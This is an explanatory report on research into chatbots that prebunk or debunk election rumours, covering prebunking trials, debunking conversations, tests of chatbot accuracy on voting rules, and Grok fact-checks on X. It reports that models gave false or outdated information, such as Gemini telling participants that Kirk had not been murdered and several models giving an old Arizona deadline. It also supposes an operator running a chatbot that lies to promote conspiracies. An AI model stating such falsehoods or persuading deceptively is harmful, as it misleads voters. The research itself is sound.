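Good prebunks take experts a long time to write. Mitchell Linegar, who led two trials of automated prebunking, told Caltech that a prebunk must present the false claim clearly enough for readers to understand it, but not so persuasively that it does harm.

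For the first trial, described in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an article promoting claims of voter fraud and facts from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. They reviewed the model's drafts and revised their instructions until a draft needed no edits. The model then used the same instructions to write about four other rumours without human review.

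In August 2024, 4,293 registered US voters read either a prebunk or an unrelated article about remote work. They then read an article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted the rumour. Compared with the unrelated article, the prebunk lowered belief in the rumour by about 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and a smaller effect remained a week later. The prebunk helped most where the Breitbart article was most persuasive. For example, belief in a rumour about voter rolls rose by 1.01 points without the prebunk and by 0.05 with it.

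Linegar and colleagues found no sign that the unreviewed prebunks worked less well. But they had reviewed only the prebunk about voter fraud, so the comparison also involves different rumours and Breitbart articles. The result is therefore weak evidence that an election office could skip the review.

### A trial in the last days of the 2024 campaign

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which compared articles with conversations. The first survey ran from October 24 to November 4, 2024, and 5,432 registered voters took it. A week after the election, 4,385 of them (81%) took a second.

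The researchers randomly assigned about nine in ten participants to a chatbot and the rest to an article. GPT-4o wrote the text for both, and the core information was the same. Some participants got a prebunk about either inaccurate voter rolls or voting by non-citizens. The control group got a placebo in the same format, about making a plan to vote and the voting rights of people with felony convictions.

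The chatbot followed a script in which it introduced two rumours, gave the arguments against them, asked what the participant thought and answered questions. Everyone then read two short published articles promoting the rumours, such as the claim that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada. They then rated their agreement with the rumours and their confidence in the national vote count, both from 0 to 10. The table shows how much prebunking changed these ratings compared with the placebo. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

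| Group | Belief in the rumours at the start | Effect on belief, same day | Effect on belief, after the election | Effect on confidence, same day | Effect on confidence, after the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.7 | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.08* |
| Democrats | 2.5 | −0.29 | −0.07* | +0.11* | +0.09* |
| Independents | 4.4 | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.14* | +0.07* |
| Republicans | 7.1 | −0.31 | −0.19* | +0.25 | +0.06* |

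Prebunking worked about equally well for all three groups at first, and it did not backfire among Republicans, who believed the rumours most. But the effect was only a third of a point, which does little to close the gap of more than four points between the parties. More than half of the effect came from preventing a rise in belief. The false articles raised belief by about 0.19 points in the placebo group, whereas belief fell by 0.13 points in the prebunking group.

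Participants also became less likely to believe rumours on the topic their prebunk had not covered. This effect was larger, at 0.48 points on the same day and 0.44 after the election. Linegar and colleagues take it as a sign of broader resistance to election rumours. It may be larger partly because participants had not just read two persuasive articles on the uncovered topic.

The gain in confidence had mostly disappeared by the second survey. By then Donald Trump had won, and Republicans' confidence in the count had risen by roughly a point relative to other voters', a change several times as large as the prebunk's effect. Prebunking had no significant effect on people's confidence in their own ballots or their county's count, so a rumour about Eastmere's clerks would probably need its own prebunk.

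The researchers had expected the chatbot to work better than the article, but they found no clear difference. Only 624 people were in the article group, so the trial could have missed a modest difference. If the two formats work about equally well, election offices can use the article, which costs less and doesn't require readers to hold a conversation.

In both trials, participants read the falsehood minutes after the warning, which favoured prebunking. Real voters may see it weeks later, or may have heard it before they get the warning.

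### Correcting rumours while facts are still emerging

Prebunking requires anticipating the rumour, which is hardest after a sudden event. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. Conspiracy theories about the fatal shooting of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 spread just as quickly.

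In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking conversations 3 to 11 days after the Trump shooting and 6 to 8 days after Kirk's death. They analysed 472 US adults in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all of whom had expressed or leaned towards a conspiratorial view of the event. Participants explained their theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Half then discussed it with Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

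The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points for the Trump shooting and 7.5 for the Kirk killing compared with the debate about pets, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with the list of facts. The list by itself therefore lowered belief very little. In the prebunking trial, an article did about as well as a chatbot, but that article addressed the exact rumours participants were about to read, whereas a general list of facts can't address each person's own theory.

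Earlier experiments, including those in *Just the Facts* (2026), had found that such conversations work mainly because the model supplies relevant evidence. Little evidence existed about the Trump gunman, who had left no manifesto, so the model more often advised caution while so much was unknown, asked what evidence would support the person's suspicion, and recommended checking reliable sources. After the Kirk killing, when officials had released more information, the model argued much as it does against old conspiracy theories.

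A chatbot can therefore weaken belief in a new conspiracy theory without knowing what happened. That could help an election office in the hours before anyone knows why a ballot box arrived late. But advice to wait for evidence would also make people doubt a true accusation. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may be real conspiracies and hope that debunking would fail in those cases, but their two experiments could not test this.

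Models may also lack information about recent events. In 34 cases in the second experiment, Gemini gave the participant the false information that nobody had murdered Kirk, probably because its training data ended before his death. Leaving these cases out barely changes the average effect. But a public service that made the same mistake during an election could start a rumour.

The evidence for lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman, later charged with attempted assassination, hid on Trump's property. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth about the second gunman. The conversations in the Kirk experiment had no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church. Neither experiment concerned voting, although both dealt with highly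 political events and the conversations worked about equally well across parties.

### Are chatbots accurate enough?

A chatbot that corrects rumours will also get ordinary questions about voting. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested six models on questions about voting in ten US states. For each state, it asked every model 15 questions that a voter might ask and five loaded questions based on misleading claims, in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers.

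In English, 71% of the answers to the voters' questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something important, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. The models differed widely:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
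| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 |

The same models did much better on the loaded questions. They refuted the misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and almost never affirmed it.

ISD chose states with recent rule changes or past controversies, so the error rates it found are probably higher than the national average. It also asked each question only once and tested five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards in the public apps.

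States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of accuracy. The nonprofit collected 899 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search feature in two rounds. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, it found no factual errors.

Some of that improvement may come from changes in the test and in Google's product. The second round covered three states instead of six, and during that round Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which can't misstate a deadline. Accurate answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and it mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of all its answers.

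Chatbots' error rates vary by model and depend heavily on the kind of question. States United asked common questions about registration, dates and candidates, while ISD also asked about unusual state rules. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a broader test by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Chatbots have probably improved since early 2024, when most testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model's inaccurate answer was that Californians could vote by text message.

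Newer falsehoods are also harder for chatbots than the old ones in ISD's test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, journalists and the ratings company NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. Most of the stories were not about elections. The chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results, and the AI summaries above those results failed most often.

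### How a model can reject a rumour and get the deadline wrong

The answer to a famous rumour about the 2020 election doesn't change, and journalists have published it many times. Election deadlines, however, vary by state and can change between elections, while pages with the old dates stay online. Training a model to detect false premises doesn't help with questions about deadlines, because a voter who asks for a date hasn't made a false claim.

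In Arizona, for example, voters can confirm their identity after the election if officials can't match the signature on their ballot. They used to have five business days to do this in federal elections, but a temporary law changed the limit to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit in at least one language. In 2026 the deadline was Sunday, November 8, but a voter given the old limit would have thought it was Tuesday, November 10.

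A model can also have the right information and leave it out. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on their postal ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. Ten of 12 answers mentioned the signature check when ISD asked about this rule directly, but only 4 of 36 did when it asked three broader questions about postal voting.

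The models did better on specific accusations of past fraud than on vaguer worries about voting machines or people collecting other voters' ballots. Fewer fact-checks have settled those worries. The Brennan Center's tests fit the same pattern, with chatbots rejecting every conspiracy theory but often getting details wrong.

Restricting a chatbot to official material could reduce such mistakes. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) gave California voters either a chatbot with access to the state's official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide. Those with the chatbot answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures better and were less overconfident. The chatbot had no clear effect on reported turnout or vote choice. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally use a verified database.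 He added that most voters won't spend hours researching at the county clerk's office, so a chatbot's errors should be compared with what voters would otherwise do.

### Who would talk to a corrective chatbot?

Many people who believe election rumours may not want to discuss them with a chatbot. In the advertising test on Meta's platforms, fewer than 1% of people who saw an invitation to a political chat took part. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that only 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so.

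On social media, though, people already ask for fact-checks without being recruited. X users can reply to a post to ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true, and Grok answers publicly. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample that implies nearly half a million requests in two months. They cite research by Renault and colleagues in which the people asking Grok leaned Republican. Republicans believed the rumours most in the prebunking trial, so public requests may reach some people whom a voluntary programme would miss.

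These checks also cover posts that other systems don't. *Asking Grok* (2026) found little overlap between the posts users ask about and those with Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed a note.

The quality of Grok's verdicts is harder to judge. Renault and colleagues compared an earlier version with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a given fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Either Grok is close to professional standard or these posts were too ambiguous for agreement to show much. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in the 2026 sample named or linked to a source, so readers often had no easy way to check them. Wack and Warren did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs.

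### Too much trust and too little

If voters learn to trust chatbots for corrections, an operator can exploit that trust with a chatbot that lies. The same model can promote a conspiracy theory about as effectively as it debunks one, and people who trust AI more are easier to persuade in both directions. Even an honest chatbot may not be neutral. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky warns voters against treating AI as a neutral source. His team is studying how answers vary between users.

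One defence is to warn people before they talk to a persuasive model. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested this by showing some participants a general warning first, and, as the title indicates, the warning helped.

But scepticism can also weaken honest corrections. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful while discussing economic misconceptions with 2,144 Americans. Some participants first saw a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, with a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside one of that party's politicians. The conversation changed their views 28% less than it changed the views of people who saw no message. Only 22.1% of them completely abandoned the misconception, compared with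 34.4% of those who saw no message. Participants who saw the message also wrote more and argued back more, so it had not simply made them lose interest.

An influence operation could therefore make a corrective chatbot less effective by calling it partisan, without rebutting anything it writes. A message that mentioned bias without naming a party did less damage than the partisan ones. Warnings for voters should probably leave out party names too and explain how to check an answer, so that people don't dismiss every chatbot along with the misleading ones.

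### Who decides what counts as a rumour?

Whoever runs a corrective chatbot chooses which claims it disputes and which sources it treats as true. Linegar's team is working with state officials on chatbots that answer from each state's own laws. That makes sense for deadlines, which the state sets, but is more awkward when the officials themselves are accused of wrongdoing. If residents of Eastmere suspect the clerk's office of counting a box of ballots twice, a chatbot run by that office is a poor source on the question, even if its answer is right.

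Linegar and colleagues reply that prebunking is not censorship, because it adds information and removes nothing. People remain free to read the rumour and believe it. Publishing the instructions and source material, as they did for the first trial, also lets outsiders see how the operator has framed a dispute. Still, a government could use the same method, without deleting any posts, to prepare the public to reject a true accusation.

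Official sources can also disappear. The researchers in the first trial took their facts from CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page, which is no longer on the agency's website, so they had to link to an archived copy from January 2025. An automated system that depends on one agency would lose its evidence, or have to accept new claims, whenever the agency's leadership changed its position.

A corrective chatbot also has to confirm true claims. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false in Wack and Warren's study, it rated 51.4% true. The researchers checked a sample with a second model, from Perplexity. When that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The two models may make some of the same mistakes, but the results suggest that people often doubt accurate claims. A chatbot built only to debunk would serve those users badly.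 Wack and Warren also cite experiments in which efforts against misinformation made accurate information seem less credible.

Developers could guard against a chatbot wrongly rejecting true accusations by testing it on both true and false ones and publishing how often it makes this mistake. The prebunking trials and debunking experiments included no true accusations of wrongdoing, so they couldn't measure how often this happens.
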